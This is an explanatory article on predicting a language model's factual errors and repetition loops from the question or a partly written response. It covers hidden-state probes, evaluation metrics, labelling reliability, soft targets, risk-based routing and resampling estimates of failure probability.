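# Forecasting a language model's errors from a partly written response

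## What is being predicted, and at what moment

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers a small piece at a time. Some answers contain errors, and a false sentence usually reads as smoothly as a true one. Because the model writes in order, part of the answer exists before the error appears. Researchers working on early prediction study whether the words written so far, or the model's internal computations up to that point, can be used to predict the error. A program that could do this might stop the answer, restart it or fetch a source before anyone reads something false.

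### How an answer comes about

A language model writes its response in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. At each step, the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, the *prefix*, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then either picks the most likely token or uses sampling, which draws a token at random but favors the more likely ones. It adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

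Because responses are sampled randomly, a model can give different answers to the same question. Each sampled response is a *run*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. They argue that models guess because training and grading reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

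Suppose someone asks a language model when the mathematician Emmy Noether was born. In one run, it correctly answers "Emmy Noether was born on 23 March 1882 in Erlangen". In another, it answers "Emmy Noether was born on 14 April 1885 in Erlangen", with an invented date. Both answers start with the same five words.

While computing its probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical small open model. Every layer produces a list of some thousands of numbers for the token, the *hidden state*. Nobody designed these numbers to have a meaning, but some of them move together with properties of the text, and a *probe* exploits this. It is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

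score = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* using examples with known outcomes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes like this to estimate the chance that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. The probe needs negligible computation compared with the model, so each estimate is available at the same time as its token.

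A high score means only that the current hidden state resembles states that accompanied failures in the training examples. The resemblance may come from the topic or length of the answer. A *monitor* scores a response as the model generates it and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some monitors don't use a probe and instead compute the score from the emitted words or the model's token probabilities.

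### Four kinds of failure

"Cognitive failure" is a loose label for several kinds of error in model output. *Confabulation* is fluent, specific and false content that a model states as fact, like Noether's invented birthday. Most papers call this "hallucination", a word that also covers claims unsupported by a document the user supplied. The meaning of "confabulation" also varies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it only for errors that recur however the question is phrased, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors that rewording fixes. The definition above covers both.

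In derailed reasoning, a model that writes out intermediate steps takes a wrong one and builds on it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes unsupported premises, invalid inferences and the later reuse of an earlier mistake. In a repetition loop, the model repeats a phrase or pattern until it runs out of tokens. In a failed agent task, a model uses tools over many steps but does not complete the task.

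A monitor that works on one of these may be useless on another. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that the first token of a false passage tends to stand out by its high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over many candidates. In a loop, each token follows from the previous cycle, and De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that the model generates it with high confidence. A monitor that looks for high entropy would therefore miss the loop. It could also miss some confabulations. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn" errors, which a model repeats in run after run with low entropy, much as it repeats real knowledge.

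The failures also differ greatly in length. In the data Snel and Oh used, the median false passage is six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. The loops De Negri and colleagues studied continue to a limit of 4,096 tokens. An alarm twenty tokens after the failure starts can prevent nearly all the wasted output of a loop, but a false date is already complete by then.

However, some of what probes read seems to be common to several kinds of error. The detectors in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) were trained only on reasoning errors, but they could pick out a true statement from slightly altered false ones. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on invented entities flagged wrong answers to mathematics problems. Both results concern recognizing errors already in the text, so they don't show whether predicting errors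 in advance also generalizes across kinds of error.

### The onset, and three jobs for a monitor

An alarm is early or late relative to the *onset*, the first token of the failure. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) writes the onset as θ = min{*t* : *y*ₜ = 1}, where *y*ₜ is 1 if an annotator marked token *t* as false and 0 otherwise. If a response has no false token, its onset is infinity. In the failing Noether run, counting each word as one token, the onset is token 6, the "14".

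De Negri and colleagues distinguish three tasks. *Response classification* assigns one label to the finished text. *Failure detection* raises an alarm once the failure has begun, and the *detection delay* is the number of tokens from the onset to the alarm. *Early warning* raises the alarm before the onset, and the *lead time* is the number of tokens from the alarm to the onset. Of the three, only early warning allows intervention before the failure begins. A *pre-generation forecast* is a prediction made from the question alone, before the model generates the first token.

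| Position | Sound run | Failing run | An alarm at this point of the failing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | (question only) | (question only) | Pre-generation forecast |
| 1 | Emmy | Emmy | Early warning, lead time 5 |
| 2 | Noether | Noether | Early warning, lead time 4 |
| 3 | was | was | Early warning, lead time 3 |
| 4 | born | born | Early warning, lead time 2 |
| 5 | on | on | Early warning, lead time 1 |
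| **6** | 23 | **14** | **Onset**: detection, delay 0 |
| 7 | March | April | Detection, delay 1 |
| 8 | 1882 | 1885 | Detection, delay 2 |
| 9 | in | in | Detection, delay 3 |
| 10 | Erlangen | Erlangen | Detection, delay 4 |
| After 10 | (finished) | (finished) | Response classification |

Up to "on", the two runs in the example are the same text in reply to the same question, so the model's hidden states are also the same. Any monitor that raises an alarm at token 5 of the failing run must therefore raise a false alarm at token 5 of the correct one. Such a monitor can still detect the risk of an error. For example, the model might give "23" a probability of 60 per cent and spread the rest over other days, so that the draw at token 6 decides which of the two answers appears. A forecast at token 5 can be well founded and still be unable to distinguish these two runs. If two runs diverge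 earlier, in their wording or in a reasoning step, the prefix can carry information specific to one of them.

### Four numbers and ten responses

Suppose a monitor gives each of ten responses one score, and four of the responses turn out to contain a failure. With a threshold of 0.5, it raises five alarms.

| Response | Score | Outcome | Alarm at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | Failing | Yes |
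| B | 0.85 | Failing | Yes |
| C | 0.74 | Sound | Yes |
| D | 0.66 | Failing | Yes |
| E | 0.51 | Sound | Yes |
| F | 0.43 | Sound | No |
| G | 0.38 | Failing | No |
| H | 0.27 | Sound | No |
| I | 0.15 | Sound | No |
| J | 0.08 | Sound | No |

*Recall* is the share of failing responses that set off an alarm, here three of four, or 0.75. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound responses that set one off, here two of six, or 0.33. *Precision* is the share of alarms set off by failing responses, here three of five, or 0.60. All three change with the threshold. At 0.8 the monitor raises no false alarms, so precision rises to 1.0, but recall drops to 0.50.

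AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. For example, four failing and six sound responses make 24 pairs. If the failing response scores higher in 20 of them, the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

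Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how common failures are. In the table, 40 per cent of responses fail. Among the test responses that De Negri and colleagues sampled from Apertus, an open Swiss model, 3.2 per cent ended in a loop. If failures in the table were that rare, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, about 7 alarms in 100 would be correct.

AUROC over whole responses also doesn't measure when an alarm occurs. If a monitor scores every token, its scores must be reduced to one per response, commonly the highest, regardless of where in the response that score falls. In the Noether run, an alarm at "born" would count the same as an alarm at "Erlangen". De Negri and colleagues designed their evaluation protocol, PREWARN, to count the two separately.

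### Who decides what counts as a failure

Every figure above depends on how the outcome column is filled in. The simplest method compares the answer with a stored reference answer. An exact match is enough for a bare date. For sentences, researchers often measure overlapping words, typically with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) evaluates the same detectors with ROUGE-L labels and again with labels from a second language model acting as judge. One simple detector measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Its AUROC was 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels, although the detector and the answers were the same.

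The human check in that study favoured the judge, but a weakness of judges is that their labels depend on the question they are given. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers. They instructed the judge either to mark anything the reference answer did not support or to decide whether the answer was factually correct. If the reference for Noether were only "23 March 1882", the sound run would fail the first test because the reference does not mention Erlangen.

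The choice of instruction had a large effect on GPT-5.4. With the first instruction, it labeled 144 correct answers as hallucinations, out of 300 answers from the small model Mistral-7B. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.02 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second instruction raised it to 0.62, so using a strong model as the judge does not by itself ensure reliable labels. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement hardly changed (0.69 against 0.71). Two humans who independently labeled a subset of the 900 answers reached 0.81.

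A judge that usually agrees with human labels can still make mostly one kind of error. The judge in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) matched human labels on 95.3 per cent of answers to a set of misconception-prone questions. It missed almost no errors, but it marked 8.5 per cent of the correct answers as wrong.

The effect of such mistakes depends on whether they correlate with the monitor's scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that label errors unrelated to the score pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, while correlated errors distort the comparison between methods. Among the ten responses, if a labeller wrongly marks J, the lowest scorer, as failing, AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.64. Suppose instead that C is a long, correct answer, that the monitor gives long answers high scores,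 and that the labeller tends to mark them wrong. If the labeller marks C as a failure, AUROC rises to 0.92 only because the monitor and the labeller share a bias against long answers. Santilli and colleagues found this interaction with length in common benchmarks.

Finding where an error begins is harder than judging whether a response contains one. For *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model answers with false passages marked by hand, two annotators agreed on 91.8 per cent of responses but only 78.8 per cent of passages. When the source documents are long, even judging the whole response is difficult. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were about 77 per cent accurate alone and 89 per cent accurate where two of them agreed.

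Obeso and colleagues used a model with web search to mark the errors. It found 80.6 per cent of the errors they had planted in a test set and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the entities they had not altered. They also note that a marked passage often begins before the mistake. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final digits are wrong. If the failing Noether run had read "23 March 1885", an annotator who marks the whole date would put the onset at "23", and one who marks the first wrong token would put it at "1885". An alarm at "March" would count as detection under the first annotation and as early warning under the second.

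Misplacing the onset by one token can matter a good deal. Snel and Oh measured an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of a false passage and only slightly above 0.5 for the tokens after it. If the onset is marked one token late, that first token, the easiest to detect, falls before the marked onset, and an alarm on it is wrongly counted as a forecast.

The marked start of a loop can be wrong by hundreds of tokens. De Negri and colleagues had a model judge quote the place where each loop began, then had people check the test responses. On Apertus, 13 of 139 onsets were off by 256 tokens or more, and in ten of those the judge had placed the onset between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. Any alarm between the true onset and the judge's later one counted as a warning, even though the loop had already started. After the correction, the monitors flagged a smaller share of the 256 tokens before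 the onset. The share fell by up to 0.05 on familiar kinds of prompt and by up to 0.12 on new ones.

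## Forecasts made before the first token

A pre-generation forecast is one number for the whole question. Researchers check it against whether the finished answer was wrong, so nobody has to mark where the error starts.

### From a question to a risk score

A language model processes the question before it writes the first token of an answer, producing one hidden state per question token at each layer. "When was Emmy Noether born?" is about eight tokens long, so a model with 32 layers produces about 250 hidden states before it starts to answer.

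A pre-generation probe usually reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at a middle or later layer, because the model computes that state from the whole question. Some probes average the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens instead.

To build the probe, researchers take several thousand questions with known answers. They store the model's hidden states for each question, let the model answer, and grade the result. They then train the probe to predict the grades from the hidden states. For a new question, the probe estimates the risk of a wrong answer without needing a reference answer. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured 0.05 seconds for such an estimate, compared with 3.37 seconds for an answer of up to 50 tokens.

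### The first probes

Ji and colleagues worked mainly with Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 15 kinds of task, including translation and summarization. On average, their probe's forecasts were right 84.3 per cent of the time. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately worked much worse, because the answer was nearly always yes.

That accuracy depends partly on the labels. The researchers scored each answer with three automatic measures and labeled it sound or hallucinated only when all three agreed. If they left out the answers on which the measures disagreed, the rest would be easier to forecast than answers in ordinary use.

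Two further tests suggest what information the probe used. A probe trained on question answering was right 73.3 per cent of the time on new question-answering datasets but only 65.1 per cent on translation, and one trained on translation was right only 37.5 per cent of the time on question answering. Much of what the probes had learned was therefore specific to the kind of task. When a probe predicted Llama2's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral-7B, accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6 to 81.0 per cent. Since Mistral's hidden states can't record what Llama2 in particular has learned, most of the signal must have come from something the two models share, such as trouble with obscure subjects.

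*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trained similar classifiers for a wider range of models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that guessing would be right half the time. For Llama3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the classifier was right 73.1 per cent of the time from the question alone. Reading the answer as well raised this only to 74.3 per cent.

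They then cut the last one, two or three tokens off each question. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for some of their models. MMLU consists of exam questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

| Model and question set | Whole question | One token cut | Two cut | Three cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Natural Questions | 71.8 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 73.1 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 68.1 |
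| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU | 92.3 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

The classifier's accuracy mostly falls when the end of the question is removed, but it stays well above 50 per cent. "When was Emmy Noether" doesn't reveal whether the user wants her date of birth or death, yet a model that has learned little about Noether will probably get either date wrong. A classifier can often predict errors from the subject and style of a question. On MMLU, though, removing the final three tokens lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so some of the signal depends on exactly what the user asks.

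### The expected error rate as a target

Both of these early probes learned from one answer per question, which causes a problem when the model answers the same question differently in different runs. Suppose, as before, that the model gives "23" a probability of 60 per cent when it reaches Noether's birthday, and that every other continuation leads to a wrong date. It then fails in 40 per cent of runs. But if researchers grade only its most likely answer, they label the question "right", just as they would a question the model never gets wrong.

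Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, therefore train the probe on the model's expected error rate:

*p*\*(*x*) = E[**1**(answer wrong) | *x*]

*x* is the question, and **1**(answer wrong) equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expectation E averages over all the answers the model might sample, weighted by their probabilities. For the Noether question, *p*\* is 0.4. The gap between *p*\* and a single label can be wider than it is there. If a model gives the correct date with probability 0.2 and each of eight wrong dates with probability 0.1, its most likely answer is correct and the label is 0, but *p*\* is 0.8.

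Nobody can list every possible answer, so Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample ten per question and use the share that are wrong, called the *soft target*. Four wrong answers out of ten give a soft target of 0.4. Its average over repeated draws is *p*\*, and its variance is *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)/*N* for *N* samples. At *p*\* = 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.49 with one sampled answer and 0.15 with ten. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same right-or-wrong grades has a lower variance. The label from the most likely answer has no sampling noise, but it is biased, and repeating it doesn't reduce the bias because the answer never changes.

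Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the soft target *ŷ* and the probe's output *r*:

loss = −[*ŷ* log *r* + (1 − *ŷ*) log(1 − *r*)]

With *ŷ* = 0.4, the loss is smallest at *r* = 0.4. The probe is pushed towards a risk rather than a verdict.

Their probe also combines the question's tokens differently. It is an *attention probe*, which takes a weighted average of the tokens' hidden states *h*ⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ), where *q* is a vector learned in training. It can give a name more weight than the word "the", for example, whereas a plain average weights them equally.

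Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five small open models on three sets of questions. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a paragraph containing the answer, replacing the single label with the soft target raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.048. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, the gain ranged from zero for two of the models to 0.081. Across all three sets, the soft-target probes had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 for prompt length alone. The prompts include a text to answer from, so at least some of the errors are misreadings rather than gaps in what the model has learned.

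Sampling more answers per question gave better targets. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.525 with three answers to 0.583 with ten. Researchers need to generate these extra answers only once, during training. But on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.744 with single labels to 0.570 with soft ones. Soft targets look useful for short free-form answers, but the case for using them everywhere is weak.

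### Routing questions by their risk

A risk score is useful if a system can treat risky questions differently. In *HALT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a router that does this. The default model starts answering immediately while a small network estimates the risk from the question's hidden states. If the risk is low, the user receives the answer without delay. If it is high, the system sends the question to a slower pipeline, such as a stronger model or one that searches for documents first. They estimate that rerouting delays a question by less time than the default model takes to generate one token.

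The network has millions of parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe, and it reads every token of the question at an intermediate layer. It learned from one answer per question, graded by the model GPT-4o. The researchers didn't sample several because of the cost. Across four question sets and three models, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 when it read only the question. In eleven of the twelve combinations it beat semantic entropy, a method that must sample several answers to each new question and measure how much their meanings differ. Letting the network read the finished answer as well raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.07.

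The forecasts are therefore fairly good, but there is little evidence yet that the router improves answers. The preprint has the placeholder "xxx" where the gain in correctness should be. It does report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rises from 85.7 per cent to 91.6 per cent when the model declines the riskiest fifth of the questions, and to 97.7 per cent when it declines the riskiest three fifths. But an appendix gives the model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7 per cent, so the 85.7 per cent figure is in doubt.

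The highest AUROCs come from models that answer questions about images. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, G and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on 10,000 image-question pairs. They trained separate probes on the output of the image encoder, on the last image token inside the language model and on the last token of the question. Probes on the last question token reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the models and 0.61 for the eighth.

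Two thirds of those questions have a yes-or-no answer, which makes errors easier to predict. The last hidden state before generation fixes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as first tokens, so a probe on that state has access to something very close to the answer. The average AUROC was 0.69 on questions about knowledge and identity, such as naming a landmark, which are the most similar to the question about Noether's birthday. It was 0.46 on questions about the order of events, though the data held out from training included only about 34 of these.

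For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe on the image encoder alone, which has no access to the question, reached 0.79. The 10,000 pairs come from six benchmarks that differ in their pictures and difficulty, so much of the score may come from recognizing the kind of picture.

An AUROC above 0.9 still leaves many false alarms when most answers are right. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, the seven better probes caught 57 to 80 per cent of the hallucinations, with a precision of 49 to 57 per cent. About half of the questions refused by a system that refused every flagged question would therefore have received a correct answer. Kogilathota and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to report these figures, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

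### Conformal calibration

A system can also decline to forecast when the probe's score is too uncertain. Ashok and May (2025) built early-warning systems this way in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, drawing on *conformal prediction*, a method for attaching a stated error rate to any classifier's output.

The method needs a set of questions, say nine, that were kept out of the probe's training. The probe estimates the probability that the model will fail on each question, and researchers then observe the outcome. The *nonconformity score* is 1 minus the probability the probe gave to the actual outcome, so a large score means the forecast was far off.

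| Question | Forecast probability of failure | Outcome | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Failing | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | Sound | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.90 | Failing | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | Sound | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.80 | Failing | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.25 | Sound | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.70 | Failing | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.40 | Sound | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.72 | Sound | 0.72 |

Say the operator tolerates an error rate α of 0.2. With *n* questions, the cutoff is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the eighth smallest, 0.40. For a new question, the method keeps every outcome with a nonconformity score of 0.40 or less, which means every outcome the probe gives a probability of at least 0.60. If the probability of failure is 0.85, only "failing" remains, and the system raises an alarm. If it is 0.55, neither outcome reaches 0.60, so the system defers and lets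 the model answer.

The error rate follows from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the ten. It is therefore among the eight lowest 80 per cent of the time, and in those cases the method keeps the true outcome. This holds even for a bad probe, but a bad probe has large scores and therefore a high cutoff, so the method often keeps both outcomes and forecasts nothing. The argument fails if new questions differ in kind from the old ones.

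In their experiments, Ashok and May used a simpler rule. They set the threshold at the lowest confidence at or above which at least 90 per cent of forecasts on the held-out questions were right. Confidence here is the probability of the likelier outcome. In the table, that threshold is 0.75. All six forecasts at or above it are right, and lowering it to 0.72 would include the wrong forecast on question 9 and take accuracy below 90 per cent. The counting argument doesn't cover this rule, so accuracy can fall below 90 per cent on new questions. When the probes forecast whether Llama3.1-8B would break a required data format, their accuracy was as low as 84 per cent on one dataset.

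Forecasts of whether the model would decline to answer worked better. They were right over 90 per cent of the time, and the system made them for more than 15, 44 and 83 per cent of prompts in three datasets. For low-confidence answers, it typically made a forecast on only about 4 per cent.

None of these behaviours is a factual error. When Ashok and May tried to forecast whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, their probes were close to chance. They suggest that a linear probe cannot detect an error that the model itself cannot recognize. This is unlikely to be a general limit, since a linear probe in Miftakhova and Zaytsev's tests reached 0.69 on MMLU-Pro. A likelier explanation is that Ashok and May had the model write an explanation before choosing an option, so more of the outcome was still open at the time of the forecast. Their finding that forecasts were less accurate for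 longer outputs fits this explanation, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

### The same forecast for every run

However well they are trained, these probes cannot distinguish between runs of the same question, because every run has the same hidden states before the first token. The two Noether runs had identical hidden states up to the token where they diverged. If the model answers the Noether question ten times, a pre-generation probe gives all ten runs the same score.

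Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and four of the runs fail. Any pre-generation probe gives all ten runs the same score. Ties count as half, so the probe's AUROC among these runs is exactly 0.5, even if its AUROC is high over many questions pooled together. Even a perfect probe could only output 0.4 as the probability of failure for each run. The best guess about any single run would then be "sound", which is wrong four times in ten.

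The limit matters less as *p*\* approaches 0 or 1. At 0.98, the forecast is nearly as good as knowing the outcome of each run. Errors that a model repeats in almost every run are therefore predictable, in principle, from the question. If the software always picks the most likely token, only one run is possible, so the sampling settings change the quantity being forecast. Miftakhova and Zaytsev built their targets by sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities, and they caution that the risks may not carry over to a system that favours likely tokens more strongly.

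A forecast for the question is enough when the same decision will apply to every response to it. If the risk of error is 0.4, looking up Noether's birthday makes sense in every run, even though the model would have been right in six of ten runs without help. The same is true of routing and abstaining, provided the errors avoided are worth the extra cost or the lost answers.

A forecast made before the first token is not enough to choose the best of ten answers or to stop a bad one partway. It also can't guide a restart, because a second attempt at the same question gets the same score, so a monitor that rejected the first attempt would reject every later one. If a user asks for a biography with forty dates, a single score for the request doesn't show which date to check. These tasks need a signal that differs between runs, and no such signal exists until the model has sampled at least one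 token.

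## How early the outcome of a response is settled

After the first token, two runs of the same question can have different prefixes and different chances of failing. The *failure probability of a prefix* is that chance:

V(*t*) = P(failure | question and first *t* tokens)

V(*t*) is the probability that the response will fail if the model continues from its first *t* tokens. Before the first token, V(0) is the question's expected error rate, *p*\*. When the response is complete, V is 1 if it failed and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is settled once V comes close to either value.

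### The best possible forecast

No monitor can forecast better than V(*t*). A monitor may read hidden states as well as words, but the model computes those states from the question and the prefix, so they contain nothing about which tokens the software will draw next. Count a failure as 1 and a sound response as 0. If a monitor gives the prefix a score *s*, its expected squared error is

V(1 − V) + (*s* − V)²

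A perfect monitor sets *s* = V, which makes the second term zero. The first term is still 0.25 at V = 0.5 and about 0.05 at V = 0.95.

V also has no predictable drift, because its average over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, equals its current value. If one token would raise the risk, at least one other would lower it.

Suppose someone asks for one sentence about Emmy Noether's birth, and the model has learned where she was born but not when. After "Emmy Noether was born", it writes "in" or "on" with equal probability. "In" nearly always leads to "Erlangen", and 5 per cent of those continuations fail. "On" leads to a date, and 95 per cent of those fail. At token 4, therefore,

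V(4) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5

If the model draws "on", V jumps from 0.5 to 0.95, although the text contains nothing false yet. A monitor that detects the danger can raise an alarm at "on", at least one token before the error begins. Just before "on" is drawn, the best forecast for every run is 0.5.

In the earlier Noether example, by contrast, V stayed at 0.4 until the model sampled the day. If V doesn't change before the onset, the prefix doesn't improve on a forecast made from the question.

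### Estimating the probability by resampling

Researchers estimate V(*t*) by cutting a response after token *t*, having the model continue it many times, and taking the share of continuations that fail. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes this method as a way to choose training examples for a language model. In one mathematics solution, the model happened to sample the word "negative", which turned a possible failure into a likely success. A later token, to which the model had given a probability of only 0.12, raised the risk of failure again.

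An estimate from few continuations is as noisy as a soft target built from few answers. With four continuations and V = 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.25. The table gives the chance of each result for the two prefixes in the example.

| Failures among four continuations | Estimated V | Chance if V = 0.5 | Chance if V = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | under 0.1% |
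| 2 | 0.50 | 38% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% | 81% |

Four continuations before "on" and four after it would show no rise about 11 per cent of the time. False jumps are more common. If V is 0.5 at two neighbouring tokens, two estimates from four continuations each will differ by at least 0.5 in 29 per cent of cases.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) counts a fall in the chance of success only if it is too large to plausibly be sampling noise. Drawing more continuations reduces this noise, but the compute needed to resample from every token grows with the square of the response's length.

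In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, each with eight billion parameters, on 100 multiple-choice questions. At every token for one model and every sentence for the other, they sampled 200 continuations for each likely next token, using 1.77 billion tokens in total. The noise in the estimated mix of final answers shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√*N* for *N* continuations, as independent sampling predicts. With more continuations, most of the apparent movement between neighbouring tokens disappeared. The mix stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed suddenly at a few points.

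Because V stays fairly steady between sudden changes, it can be estimated from fewer continuations. Their statistical model finds the sudden changes, then averages neighbouring estimates between them. With estimates every four tokens, this made five continuations about as informative as 25. The model did slightly worse than the raw data at the very largest changes.

### Sudden changes

Some of these changes occur when the model states something false. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses on seven kinds of task, using about a million tokens per response. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34. At that token, the model named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and nearly every continuation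 from then on ended with her name. Before that token, a monitor could have detected that the outcome was uncertain but could not have determined which name the model would sample.

The likely final answer can also change at a token that is not itself a mistake. In a school mathematics problem, it depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". In cases like this, a warning could come before the model makes an error.

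Their statistical test found at least one sudden change in 27 per cent of responses to school mathematics problems, 32 per cent of responses to questions that combine several facts and 43 per cent of responses to exam questions. It found none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. In most responses without a sudden change, one answer dominated from the first token to the last. The test counts any large shift between answers, even from one wrong answer to another, so these percentages overstate how often V itself jumps.

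### Divergence at the first token

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that a model commits to a false answer almost immediately. The experiments ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers, 20 times on each of 61 prompts designed to provoke errors. A program labeled each completion as correct, hallucinated or neither by searching for expected words and phrases.

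For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" produced 3 correct completions, such as "Naypyidaw", and 17 wrong ones, such as "Yangon". Prompts with a false premise were the most likely to produce both outcomes. The paper's full list shows 12 of 14 doing so, although its summary says 13. When a prompt mentioned an invented Treaty of Borgovia, all 20 completions were false, so V(0) was already close to 1.

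Akarlar then compared the correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their average next-token probabilities. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It was zero before the first token because all runs of a prompt start from the same state. After one token it exceeded 0.5 for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. For the other two, both arithmetic prompts, it exceeded 0.5 only after the second token.

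This result shows that the runs soon differ, but not that their outcomes are settled. Correct runs that begin with "Astana" and "the city of Astana" would also have different next-token probabilities after one token. Two of the printed completions about the Amazon flowing through Europe share the first word, "it", but one then rejects the premise and the other accepts it. A direct test would resample from the prefix after the first token and measure V there. For Myanmar's capital, the first token probably decides the outcome, but a wrong first token is also the onset of the error.

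A second experiment tested whether changing the hidden state changes the outcome. In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with the state from another run, then lets the model continue. Akarlar used eight prompts with three trials each, for 24 trials per layer and direction.

| Patch applied one token into the run | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
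|---|---|---|
| State from a hallucinated run put into a correct run: share that became hallucinated | 87.5% (layer 20) | 68.5% |
| State from a correct run put into a hallucinated run: share that became correct | 33.3% (layer 24) | 16.0% |

Akarlar interprets the asymmetry as evidence of an attractor, a state that is easy for the model to enter and hard to leave. Patching four successive tokens at layer 20 supports this interpretation, as it corrected 33.3 per cent of hallucinated runs, compared with 12.5 per cent for a single token.

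A simpler explanation is that wrong answers were already more common on these eight prompts. Without any patch, new completions were correct only 10.4 per cent of the time. A disturbance that merely made the model generate a new answer would therefore spoil many correct runs and correct few wrong ones. Akarlar tested this for corrections by inserting states from correct runs of unrelated prompts, which corrected 12.5 per cent of wrong runs. The difference from 33.3 per cent fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Corruptions had no matching control, such as patching one correct run with the state from another, so the 87.5 per cent corruption rate can't be attributed to anything specific to a hallucinated state.

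The numbers are also unstable. The corruption rate of 87.5 per cent (21 of 24 trials) comes from the best of 28 layers. When Akarlar repeated the patch at the same layer and token in another part of the study, the rate was 58.3 per cent (14 of 24). The labels add uncertainty. The word search classed all 20 completions of a prompt about the 21st president of the United States as neither correct nor hallucinated.

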